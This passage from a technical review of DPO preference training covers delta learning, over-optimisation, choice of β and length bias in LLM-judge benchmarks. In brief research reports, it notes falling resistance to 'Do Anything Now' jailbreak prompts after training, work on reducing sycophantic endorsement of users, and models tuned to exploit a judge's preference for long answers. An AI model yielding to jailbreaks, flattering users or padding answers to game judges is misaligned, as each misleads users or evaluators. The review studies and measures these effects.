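| IFEval | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| DROP | 61.2 | 31.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| Average of all eleven | 57.2 | 57.5 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead over the Tülu 3 data means little, because nearly all of it comes from AlpacaEval 2 and Geng and colleagues reported the best of five seeds for their best configuration. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The Tülu 3 developers also selected among seeds, so the practice does not clearly favour either side, but neither score represents a typical run. Matching the original data is still notable, and the result held for a second model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 when trained on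 Qwen pairs and to 54.8 on its own recipe's data.

It is less clear that the Qwen pairs were weak. Qwen 3B and the starting model had almost the same average, but Qwen 3B was ahead on seven of the eleven benchmarks and had twice the starting model's score on MATH. AlpacaEval 2, MATH and TruthfulQA accounted for about two thirds of the total gain, and Qwen 3B was ahead on all three. On these tasks the starting model may simply have learned from a better model. IFEval is clearer evidence that weaker pairs can help, because the starting model was already 7.3 points ahead of Qwen 3B and gained another 7.3.

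The pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B are a stricter test. The 1.5B model averaged 11.4 points below the starting model, yet training on its answers as the chosen ones raised the starting model's average from 57.2 to 59.3. On the nine benchmarks where the 1.5B model trailed the starting model, training improved eight scores, and the average gain across all nine was 1.7 points. This supports both conditions of the hypothesis, though the effect is much smaller than the 6.2 points from the 3B pairs.

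### How good the chosen response must be

To find out what drives the gain, Geng and colleagues paired each of the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with every other size. This gave 21 datasets, with the larger model writing the chosen responses in each. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale, and the gap between two models is the difference between their mean scores.

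Performance rose as the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data showed the same pattern. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model improved performance less than expected from their gap, probably because that model is much weaker than the one being trained. From 3B upwards, better chosen responses added little. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model produced a larger gain than SFT on responses from the 72B model, though the starting model had already received SFT on strong data.

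This comparison uses only the best-scoring dataset for each chosen model. The 1.5B model has one possible partner and the 72B model has six, so the larger models had more chances of a high score. Picking the best result should therefore have made scores rise with model size, which makes the levelling-off more convincing. The 1.5B model may have scored low partly because it had only one possible partner.

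Training on two of the 21 datasets made the starting model worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was lowering the probability of rejected answers that were much better than the model's own. Pairs with high-quality chosen responses can therefore still make a model worse if the rejected responses are nearly as good.

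### Why two weak teachers can help

The theoretical argument uses logistic regression, where a model is a vector θ that classifies an input x by the sign of their inner product. The correct classifier is θ*. If inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with no preferred direction, a model's accuracy depends only on α, the cosine of its angle with θ*:

accuracy = 1 − arccos(α) / π

A student with cosine α₀ learns from two teachers, whose cosines are α_c and α_r, with α_c greater than α_r. For every input, the better teacher's label is the chosen one and the worse teacher's label is the rejected one. The loss is the log-probability of the rejected label minus that of the chosen label. With labels of 0 and 1, a training step at learning rate η then changes the student by

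η × (y_c − y_r) × x

Inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect. Averaged over all inputs, the change points in the direction u_c − u_r, where u_c and u_r are the teachers' vectors scaled to length 1. The component of u_c − u_r along θ* is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, even if both are poor.

The direction also contains the teachers' errors, meaning everything at right angles to θ*. Accuracy improves at first if

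(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀N > 0

where N measures how far the errors in u_c − u_r overlap with the student's own errors. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so N is usually small. For a student with 80 per cent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 per cent, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90 per cent of teacher pairs meet the condition in more than 2,000 dimensions.

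The proof guarantees an improvement but not a large one. Suppose the errors of the student and both teachers are at right angles to one another. Under the average update, the best training length raises the student's accuracy from 80.0 to only 80.2 per cent. Training for slightly more than twice as long cancels the gain, and training indefinitely lowers accuracy to 57 per cent, below both teachers. Teachers that make similar mistakes are more useful, because shared errors cancel in the subtraction. If the teachers' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the best result is 81.6 per cent. This may be one reason to take both responses from the same model family. However, the loss here lacks DPO's reference model and its weight σ(−m), so the numbers don't carry over to language models.

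### Reconciling the gap with chosen quality

The formula for the DPO optimum in Pan and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 also permits extrapolation when β is below 1. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the optimum at β = 0.1 consisted almost entirely of C. The effect is already large at β = 0.5, where the formula squares the ratios of chosen to rejected frequency before multiplying them by the reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2):

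| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen divided by rejected | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Ratio squared | 0.16 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Times the reference probability | 0.08 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| Rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.77 |

If C is the best response, the ideal model gives it 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in the chosen distribution.

The formula also applies when the chosen responses are worse than the model's own. For example, suppose the probabilities of A, B and C are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) in the reference distribution, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the chosen one and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in the rejected one. Imitating the chosen responses would cut C from 50 to 20 per cent. DPO at β = 0.5 instead has its optimum at (0.04, 0.24, 0.72), which raises C to 72 per cent, because C is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. Both conditions of the delta learning hypothesis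 hold here.

The formula doesn't account for the 81 headings, because it redistributes probability among responses that occur in the data, and no training response had anywhere near that many. The network must have generalised from "three rather than two" to "more". The loss sets no stopping point, so the generalisation that takes a model beyond its training data can also go further than anyone wanted.

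The experiments conflict less than the conclusions do. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs, the low/worst pairs achieved 55 per cent of the gain from the best/worst pairs, so much of the benefit did not require the best chosen responses, though using better ones produced the rest. Geng and colleagues also find that improving the chosen responses helps when their quality is low, but they see little benefit once it reaches the level of the model in training.

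Differences in measurement may explain part of the remaining disagreement. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2, and scores on it also varied far more than the eleven-benchmark average in the Tülu experiment. Neither the quality of the chosen responses nor the gap between chosen and rejected responses explains that variation well. Llama 3B scored 18.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and its smaller partner scored 8.8, while Qwen 3B scored 17.8 and its partner 7.2. Yet the model trained on Llama pairs reached 24.9, against 36.1 for the one trained on Qwen pairs. Some other property of the responses, perhaps their style, must have contributed.

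The training settings also differed. Geng and colleagues divided each log-ratio by the response's length in tokens and set β to 5 or 10. For a 700-token response, this corresponds to a β of about 0.007 or 0.014 in the ordinary loss, compared with 0.1 in Pan and colleagues' runs. The formula's optimum extrapolates much further at such low values, but one epoch of training does not reach it.

### When the pairs differ in something other than quality

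A larger model's answers differ from a smaller one's in more than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how a fixed pair of models turns such differences into clues. Suppose a stylistic feature occurs in a share p of the chosen model's answers and a share q of the rejected model's. Guessing the preferred answer from this feature alone then succeeds with probability

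1/2 + |p − q| / 2

If one model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its answers and the other in 30 per cent, guessing from the bullet points which model wrote an answer is right 75 per cent of the time. More data from the same two models do not help, because every pair repeats the same difference. The differences can partly cancel if the pairs come from many models and each model sometimes supplies the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one.

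In one set of experiments, preference data from a single pair of models did much worse than the original OLMo 2 1B preference data, which has responses from many models and labels from an LLM judge. The single-pair datasets used the same prompts with new responses. The original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Five single-pair datasets changed it by between −0.88 and +0.67 points, with a mean of −0.14. The original data also raised the average for each of six other models, while pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B raised it for three and lowered it for three.

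The chosen response was longer in 82 per cent of the Qwen3 pairs, which made length an easy clue. Pairs from OLMo 2 models had almost no length difference and still performed poorly. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier using only formatting separated chosen from rejected responses well for one pair of models and perfectly for another (areas under the curve of 0.83 and 1.00), but this does not prove that formatting caused the poor results. A more direct test drew responses from nine models without a judge. This raised the average gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B, helped a third model slightly and did not help a fourth. The judged data still produced larger gains for all four, so diversity explains only part of the difference.

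These results show limits to the delta learning method but do not refute Geng and colleagues' findings. Curci and colleagues never tested the successful pair, in which the chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 3B and were shorter on average than the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Their first runs on single-pair data used no learning rate below 10⁻⁷, although that rate often gave the best results. They later added lower rates.

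Unwanted differences can also affect safety. Training on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs cut the Tülu model's resistance to "Do Anything Now" prompts, which try to talk a model out of its safeguards, from 87.7 to 62.3 per cent. Qwen 3B is easier to manipulate than Qwen 1.5B, scoring 49.0 against 77.7, so for this trait the larger model was the wrong one to prefer. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the Llama 3B and 1B pairs also lowered the score, to 73.0, even though Llama 3B resists better than Llama 1B.

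Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposing the Delta* that weak pairs worked about as well as strong ones for reasoning models. They trained an 8B Nemotron model on solutions to mathematical problems. Training it to prefer a 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's improved it about as much as training it on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the 7B model's solutions made it worse. When the 3B model always supplied the rejected responses, using stronger models for the chosen responses hardly changed the mathematics results but steadily improved the science and coding results.

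One of Lee and colleagues' controls makes small gains harder to interpret. They built pairs from another model's solutions to 3,500 problems, using every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Training on each of the four combinations raised mathematics accuracy from about 71.1 per cent to between 71.9 and 73.0 per cent, even when the pairs preferred incorrect answers to correct ones. They attribute this to the quality of the reasoning, which can differ regardless of the final answer, but a general effect of DPO training would also explain it. A gain of about one percentage point therefore cannot establish that a model learned the intended difference unless training on reversed pairs fails to produce a similar gain.

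The developers of the open Olmo 3 models adopted delta learning. Their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), has a section on preference tuning with delta learning for the Think models and a separate one on the Dolci Instruct preference data. According to Curci and colleagues, the developers found that delta pairs and LLM-judged pairs complement each other and that neither is strictly better. This supports adding delta pairs to judged data more than replacing judged data with them.

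### An experiment that could separate the two accounts

A direct test would independently vary the quality of the chosen responses and the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. For each prompt, researchers would collect a large pool of responses from many models, including several from the starting model, and score them all. They would then select chosen responses below, at and above the starting model's average score, and combine each level with a small, a medium and a large gap. Each model should appear about equally often as the source of chosen and rejected responses, and the length differences within pairs should be similar across all nine conditions.

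If chosen quality matters most, results at a fixed gap should keep rising as the chosen responses surpass the starting model's level. If the delta account is right, results should level off once the chosen responses reach that level, and should then depend on the gap until widening it no longer helps. SFT on each set of chosen responses would test whether the lowest level is too weak to improve the model through imitation, and DPO on reversed pairs would show any general effect of training. With five seeds each, the nine main conditions require 45 DPO runs. Pan and colleagues came closest to this design with six datasets, but they did not set their quality levels relative to the starting model. In Geng and colleagues' 21 datasets, the choice of two model sizes determined both the chosen quality and the gap.

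## How quality rises and falls within one pass over the data

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that over-optimisation, in which answers get worse while the training loss keeps falling, can begin well before DPO has used every pair once. Other teams have trained for several epochs without harm, so the number of passes over the data cannot be the deciding factor.

### The summarisation experiment

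Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. After SFT, they trained each model for one epoch on about 92,000 preference pairs. This takes about 719 steps at a batch size of 128, and the learning rate rose over the first 150 steps. They tried seven values of β with each of three losses at each model size, for a total of 63 runs with one seed each. The losses were DPO, IPO, which is (m − 1)² for a margin m, and SLiC, which is the larger of 0 and 1 − m. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones at four evenly spaced checkpoints during training and again at the end.

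With all three losses, as the constraint was loosened, the final KL divergence grew and the win rate rose, then fell. Loosely constrained runs also rose and fell in quality during training, doing best after about 25 per cent of the epoch and then declining while their KL divergence kept increasing. That checkpoint comes after about 23,000 pairs and 180 steps, only 30 of them at the full learning rate. The checkpoints are far apart, so the true peak could be well before or after this one.

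A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about three percentage points. A small drop within one run could therefore be chance, but a pattern that recurs across model sizes and losses is much harder to attribute to chance. Rafailov and colleagues also found the same pattern with Gemma 2 2B on a collection of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness.

### The curve and its peak

To describe the rise and fall, they borrowed a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for RLHF in 2023:

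R(d) = d × (a − b ln d), where d = √KL

R is the quality of the answers, here measured by the win rate, and a and b are fitted constants. For small changes to a model, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d is roughly the distance moved. The slope of the curve is

R′(d) = a − b ln d − b

which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. The second derivative is −b/d, which is negative for positive b, so this point is a maximum. Its height is b times the value of d at the peak. R returns to zero when ln d = a/b, at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance and therefore about 7.4 times the peak KL divergence.

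As an illustration, let R be the gain over the starting model, and suppose that it peaks at 20 points when the KL divergence is 16 nats. Then b is 5 and a is about 11.9:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16.9 |
| 16 | 4 | 20.0 |
| 36 | 6 | 17.8 |
| 64 | 8 | 12.3 |
| 118 | 10.9 | 0 |

In this example, a quarter of the peak KL divergence already brings 85 per cent of the gain, so stopping somewhat early costs little.

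The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall in quality, but not the logarithmic form in particular. Fitting the constants also requires runs that include the decline, so a team cannot use the formula to predict when to stop a new run.

### Why the loss permits a decline

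Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the DPO loss, which can stay the same while probability moves to responses outside the data. In RLHF, a language model can also learn to exploit the errors of a separate reward model, but DPO has no such model.

They demonstrated this with a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each of three steps, giving 27 possible sequences. The network first learned to imitate three sequences and then trained on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the preference data. Repeated DPO runs moved different amounts, as one would expect if the loss does not determine how much probability moves there.

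This explains why quality can decline, but not why it improves first. A plausible reason is that early updates mostly make unseen responses that resemble the chosen ones more likely, while later updates widen margins on pairs the model already orders correctly.

The comparison of losses gives some support to the second half of that account. IPO penalises margins above 1 as well as below it, and it produced lower KL divergences and less over-optimisation than the other losses, with almost no over-optimisation at 6.9 billion parameters. SLiC does not reward raising a margin above 1 either, but it behaved much like DPO. Removing the incentive to keep raising margins was apparently not enough without a penalty for overshooting.

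Rafailov and colleagues offer a further reason why a small β may be risky. They treat the model's probability for each next token as an implicit estimate of how good the finished response will be. The value of a partial response is then a soft average over its possible continuations:

V = β ln Σ π₀ e^(v/β)

where v is the estimated value of a continuation and π₀ is its probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives 99 per cent to a continuation worth 0, and 1 per cent to one that the trained model wrongly values at 1. V is 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. At a small β, one overrated continuation that no pair has tested can thus dominate the estimate. None of their experiments isolates this mechanism.

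### Smaller models and longer answers

At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones. It also had lower win rates and began to over-optimise almost immediately. To find out what the models were learning, Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses and fitted a line to each model's log-ratios:

ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) = γ × length(y) + error

Length explained more of the variation in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more when the KL divergence constraint was tight. A model may rely on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or must stay close to the reference model. Some relationship between length and a response's log-ratio is automatic, because the log-ratio is a sum over the response's tokens, so the differences between models are more informative than the absolute values.

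Length cannot explain the whole decline. The models relied on length most under tight constraints but over-optimised most under loose ones. Adding a length penalty at 2.8 billion parameters changed the curve, but quality still rose and then fell, and the penalty may have made the decline worse.

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a different link between overfitting and length. They argue that when DPO pushes the probability of rejected responses towards zero, it also suppresses their harmless features, including the token that ends a response. On AlpacaEval 2, their Mistral 7B model gave answers 71 per cent longer than the SFT model's at β = 0.1, and 51 per cent longer at β = 0.3. Longer chosen responses in the training data could also make answers longer. The length-weighted win rate was slightly higher at β = 0.1 (10.2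 per cent) than at β = 0.3 (9.3 per cent), so the extra length did not yet mean that quality had fallen.

### Loss and accuracy as guides

A team could avoid the decline by stopping training at the right moment if an easily computed measure showed when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither loss nor preference accuracy did. With IPO, accuracy seemed to have a weak positive relationship with the win rate, but only because larger models both ordered the pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, the relationship disappeared.

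*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem when choosing checkpoints. Stopping at the lowest evaluation loss gave a worse model than the best checkpoint available, and win rates were often higher when the loss was higher.

The shape of the loss makes this less surprising. Suppose a model orders eight of ten held-out pairs correctly with a margin of 1 and the other two incorrectly with a margin of −1. Its average loss is 0.51. If further training multiplies every margin by four, the average loss rises to 0.82, above the 0.69 of an untrained model, although the model still orders the same eight pairs correctly. The loss rises because the model is more confident about its two mistakes, which is weak evidence about the answers it will write.

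Another candidate is the change in the chosen response's log-probability. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations on tau2-bench, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. One configuration's score on banking tasks collapsed to 0.01, and another lost earlier skills in the airline and retail tasks. Checking whether the chosen responses had become more likely than under the reference model was a better way to judge checkpoints than looking at the margin or accuracy. In summarisation, by contrast, Rafailov and colleagues saw answers improve while the chosen responses became less likely. A post has many good summaries, so it matters little if one becomes less likely, but a tool call may have only one correct form.

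### A dense sweep of β

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) examined the margin as a guide by training three 7-billion-parameter base models, Mistral, LLaMA 2 and Qwen 1.5, at 13 values of β. Each main run took 200 steps with four pairs per step, so it used at most 800 pairs. Training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. Fourteen short probes measured how much more probability per token the model gave to a correct answer than to an incorrect one. The table shows part of the Mistral sweep. Its last column divides the DPO margin by β, which gives the log-ratio difference if Pollanen's margins follow the standard definition.

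| β | Logic score | DPO margin | Margin / β (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | 3.1 | 3,100 |
| 0.004 | −0.33 | 5.8 | 1,450 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | 7.3 | 913 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 5.0 | 556 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | 4.5 | 375 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | 5.0 | 250 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | 8.3 | 83 |

Mistral's logic score was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Qwen's changed smoothly, and LLaMA's stayed negative throughout. LLaMA's DPO margin correlated at −0.91 with its logic score across the 13 runs, so the runs with the largest margins did worst on logic. For Mistral the correlation was +0.27, but picking the run with the largest margin would still have meant picking β = 0.1, where the logic score was −0.38.

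This is a good reason not to choose β by the margin, but the evidence for a sharp transition is weak. The logic score is based on three probes. At β = 0.01, Mistral scored +0.04 in the main sweep, while five seeds of the same recipe averaged +0.29. That difference is larger than any positive score in the sweep. LLaMA's correlation of −0.91 is strong, but its logic score hardly changed, so the correlation reflects a consistent ordering of small differences. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a far larger test, peaked at β = 0.02. Pollanen describes the logic scores at that β as strongly negative, but the value in the sweep is −0.02.

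Pollanen also treats a larger β as stronger pressure to optimise preferences, whereas on the usual account a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. In the last column of the table, the log-ratio difference rises slightly as β increases and then falls by a factor of 37, which supports the usual account and matches what Kruzhilov's model predicts for training of limited length. On this reading, the runs at high β moved least from the reference model, so their low logic scores are not over-optimisation in Rafailov and colleagues' sense.

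Another experiment tested whether damage from a high β persists. One group of Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. A second group trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at β = 0.01. Averaged over five seeds, the first group scored +0.29 on logic and the second −0.12. A paired t-test gave p = 0.032, while a rank test gave 0.0625, the lowest two-sided value possible with five pairs. Lowering β did not undo the damage, but the second group also trained for twice as long. No group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01, so the extra steps could explain the whole difference.

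### One epoch or several

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) reported an early result that seems to contradict the summarisation experiment. They gave Mistral 7B one epoch of SFT and then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, with β = 0.1. After one epoch of DPO, the model ordered the training pairs perfectly, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting. Yet the model trained for three epochs of DPO performed best. It scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 marks, compared with 7.00 after one epoch. Its win rate on the original AlpacaEval rose from 86.1 to 90.6 per cent. Each win rate has a standard error of about one point, so the choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain the AlpacaEval gain.

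GPT-4 tends to favour verbose answers, as Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge, so greater length may explain part of the gain. In their other runs, longer DPO training made the model worse when SFT had lasted more than one epoch. When they skipped SFT, the MT-Bench score fell from 7.00 to 4.76. This is another reason for caution about Pollanen's results, which came from runs that started from base models.

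Barla and colleagues followed the decline over a longer period. They trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback with LoRA and measured their win rates against the starting models on AlpacaEval 2. For every starting model, the win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. Two of the starting models were SFT versions of Mistral 7B from the Zephyr project, so Tunstall and colleagues may have stopped training before the decline.

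As a remedy, Barla and colleagues propose training several models on separate parts of the data, giving each response the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and then rescaling. With enough models, the win rate levelled off instead of falling, as one would expect if DPO overrates responses that the data do not cover. However, a model trained on a third of the data also takes a third as many steps per epoch at the same batch size, which alone could delay the decline.

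Other results are mixed:

- In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), a second epoch on UltraFeedback helped some variants of DPO and harmed others. The best win rate, according to a reward model, was 61.3 per cent after one epoch and 59.5 after two.
- *POET* (2025) describes training a model to rewrite prompts for image generators in rounds of 10,000 examples. All measures improved for six rounds, which covered the data once. After that, images matched their prompts better but looked worse, and the average win rate fell.
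- *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) concerns a related method for making a model less ready to endorse whatever its user has done. The endorsement rate was 83.4 per cent after one epoch and 70.1 after two, and continued to fall in the third. The researchers suspect over-optimisation, because a model that endorses too little is also unhelpful.

More data can have a similar effect without any repetition. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist misleading arguments, using one-epoch runs on 20 to 100 per cent of a set of preference pairs. As the number of pairs grew, the model's resistance soon levelled off, but its willingness to accept valid corrections kept falling.

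### How both findings can hold

A model can reach perfect accuracy on its training pairs without being over-optimised. Accuracy reaches 100 per cent once every margin is positive, however small, and it does not measure the model's own answers. Zephyr, for example, memorised which answer was preferred in each training pair and still improved.

The number of steps does not explain the difference between the two cases either. Zephyr's three epochs on roughly 64,000 pairs at batch size 32 take about 6,000 steps, more than eight times as many as the summarisation runs, and both teams used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. But at Zephyr's β of 0.1, the gradient weight falls to any given level at a tenth of the log-ratio difference needed at β = 0.01. Later epochs at β = 0.1 may therefore change the model little, while a model trained with the looser constraint of β = 0.01 keeps changing within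 its first epoch.

Zephyr's learning rate also declined during training, and at 7 billion parameters it was larger than the Pythia model that deteriorated fastest. The tasks differed too, since extra length makes a summary worse but may help a chat answer win more comparisons. Tunstall and colleagues did not report KL divergence, so nobody can place their model on Rafailov and colleagues' curve.

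Pan and colleagues' two-epoch recipe uses the same β, batch size and peak learning rate as Zephyr's, then gradually lowers the learning rate. Its good results support training for two epochs under those settings, but not with a β of 0.01 or a much smaller model. A team that changes the settings needs to generate and score answers at several checkpoints, including some within the first epoch.

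## How the judge and the length of answers change the measured gain

LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, and DPO often makes a model's answers longer, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A rise in win rate can therefore overstate how much the answers have improved. One remedy is to adjust for length during training. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) divided each log-ratio by the length of the response, as Geng and colleagues also did, and got shorter answers than with ordinary DPO whatever the value of β. The more common remedy is to correct the score afterwards.

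### The length correction in AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts from five earlier test sets. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo judges the tested model's answer against a stored answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The judge receives the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's probabilities:

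P(model preferred) = σ( M + φ × tanh(d / s) + D × g )

- M is the model term, the tested model's overall advantage or disadvantage against the comparator.
- φ × tanh(d / s) is the length term. Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and φ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts follow length. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length counts for less.
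- D × g is the instruction term. Here g is the difficulty of the prompt for the comparator, and D measures how much the tested model's results depend on it.

Dubois and colleagues estimated g once, from all the models on the leaderboard. They fit M, φ and D separately for each model, so adding a model does not change the other models' scores. They then set the length term to zero and averaged over the prompts to get the length-controlled win rate.

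Suppose the three terms add up to log-odds of 0.49 on some prompt, which is a 62 per cent chance of winning. If the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the comparator's and φ is 0.54, the length term is 0.54 × tanh(1) = 0.41. Removing it leaves log-odds of 0.08, which is a corrected chance of 52 per cent.

The estimate of φ depends on differences between prompts. If a model's answers were longer by the same amount on every prompt, the length term would be constant, and the regression could not separate it from the model term. If a model writes its longest answers on the subjects it knows best, the regression can attribute the effect of knowledge to length.

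Dubois and colleagues tested an extreme case of this second problem. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only strong answers of about the comparator's length. The raw win rate was 3.7 per cent, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9 per cent because the regression attributed the bad results to shortness. The published method also penalises large values of φ, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 per cent.

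### How the correction performed in 2024

Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by comparing the corrected scores with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the p-value was 0.07, so the improvement could be due to chance. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found a larger rise, from 0.81 to 0.95, across 20 models. They used a version of the human ranking that adjusts for style, which favours a length-corrected score.

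The correction also made the score harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer concisely, its raw win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9 per cent, and it rose to 64.3 per cent when they asked for as much detail as possible. The corrected win rates were 41.9 and 51.6 per cent.

A DPO-trained Mistral model on the leaderboard, from the company Snorkel, wrote answers 28 per cent longer than the comparator's. Its raw win rate was 34.9 per cent, ahead of the much larger Claude 3 Opus at 29.0 per cent. After the correction, the Snorkel model's win rate fell to 30.0 per cent and Claude 3 Opus's rose to 40.4 per cent.

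### What remains of DPO's gain at similar lengths

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that judges respond mainly to what longer answers contain. They split the quality of a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they measure by conditional entropy. It usually grows with length.

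To test the split, they varied one part at a time in GPT-4's answers. Biased or illogical answers with a similar information mass won far less than half of their comparisons with the normal answers, as did answers padded with loosely related detail. Pasting the same answer three times in a row added length but no information, and lowered the win rate. Detailed answers beat normal ones, which beat concise ones. These results are good evidence that the judge does not reward length alone. They are weaker evidence for conditional entropy as a measure of information, because it measures how unpredictable a text is, and unpredictable text need not be useful.

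Hu and colleagues then built a benchmark that compares answers of similar length. GPT-4 wrote five comparator answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and the judge compared each tested answer with the comparator in the same length band. The table shows the win rates, in per cent, of Tülu 2 models on this benchmark before and after DPO.

| Size | Mean length (words) | Usual comparator | Length-matched comparator |
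|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.60 → 8.33 (+4.73) | 5.84 → 9.04 (+3.20) |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.35 → 10.82 (+6.47) | 8.07 → 13.17 (+5.10) |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.34 → 15.67 (+8.33) | 10.94 → 17.90 (+6.96) |

After matching answers by length, between 68 and 84 per cent of the gain in percentage points remained. But the matched win rates start from a higher level, and when win rates are near zero, a one-point rise is a larger improvement from a lower starting level. Measured in log-odds, which account for this, matching removed 47 per cent of the gain at 7B, 44 per cent at 13B and 33 per cent at 70B. DPO improved these models by more than length can explain, but length accounted for a substantial part of the measured gain. Length's share could be larger still, because two answers in the same length band can differ by almost 200 words.

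### When extra length is real quality

A longer answer may be better because it explains a step or covers a case that the shorter one omits. In that case, a correction that removes the whole effect of length also removes some real improvement. Hu and colleagues tested this by asking people to compare GPT-4's normal answers with those it gave under three instructions. The table shows the new answers' win rates in per cent.

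| Instruction | Human judges | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The raw win rate differed from the human win rate by about 4 points on average, and the length-controlled win rate differed from it by about 16. Under the third instruction, people preferred the new answers two times out of three, but the length-controlled win rate showed no improvement.

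This is consistent with the better agreement with Chatbot Arena. On the leaderboard, answer lengths differed partly because some developers had trained their models in ways that exploited the judge's bias, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiment, one model wrote longer answers because it had been asked for more content. The human judges may also have preferred longer answers regardless of quality, in which case agreement with them does not prove quality.

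DPO can add both content and padding to answers, so the raw and length-corrected win rates are most useful when reported together, along with the average answer length. If both rates rise, length alone probably doesn't explain the gain. If only the raw rate rises, the answers may have more useful content or just more words, and a length-matched comparison or human readers can help determine which.

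### Protocols and judges in 2026

Researchers still use AlpacaEval 2. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports raw and length-controlled win rates for a variant of DPO that sets β separately for each pair. The variant had a higher length-controlled win rate than ordinary DPO with a tuned β for two of four models.

Arena-Hard v2.0, a newer alternative, has 500 difficult technical prompts and 250 creative ones. It compares a model's answers with those of o3-mini on the technical prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative ones. GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 judges the answers, and the benchmark corrects for formatting as well as length.

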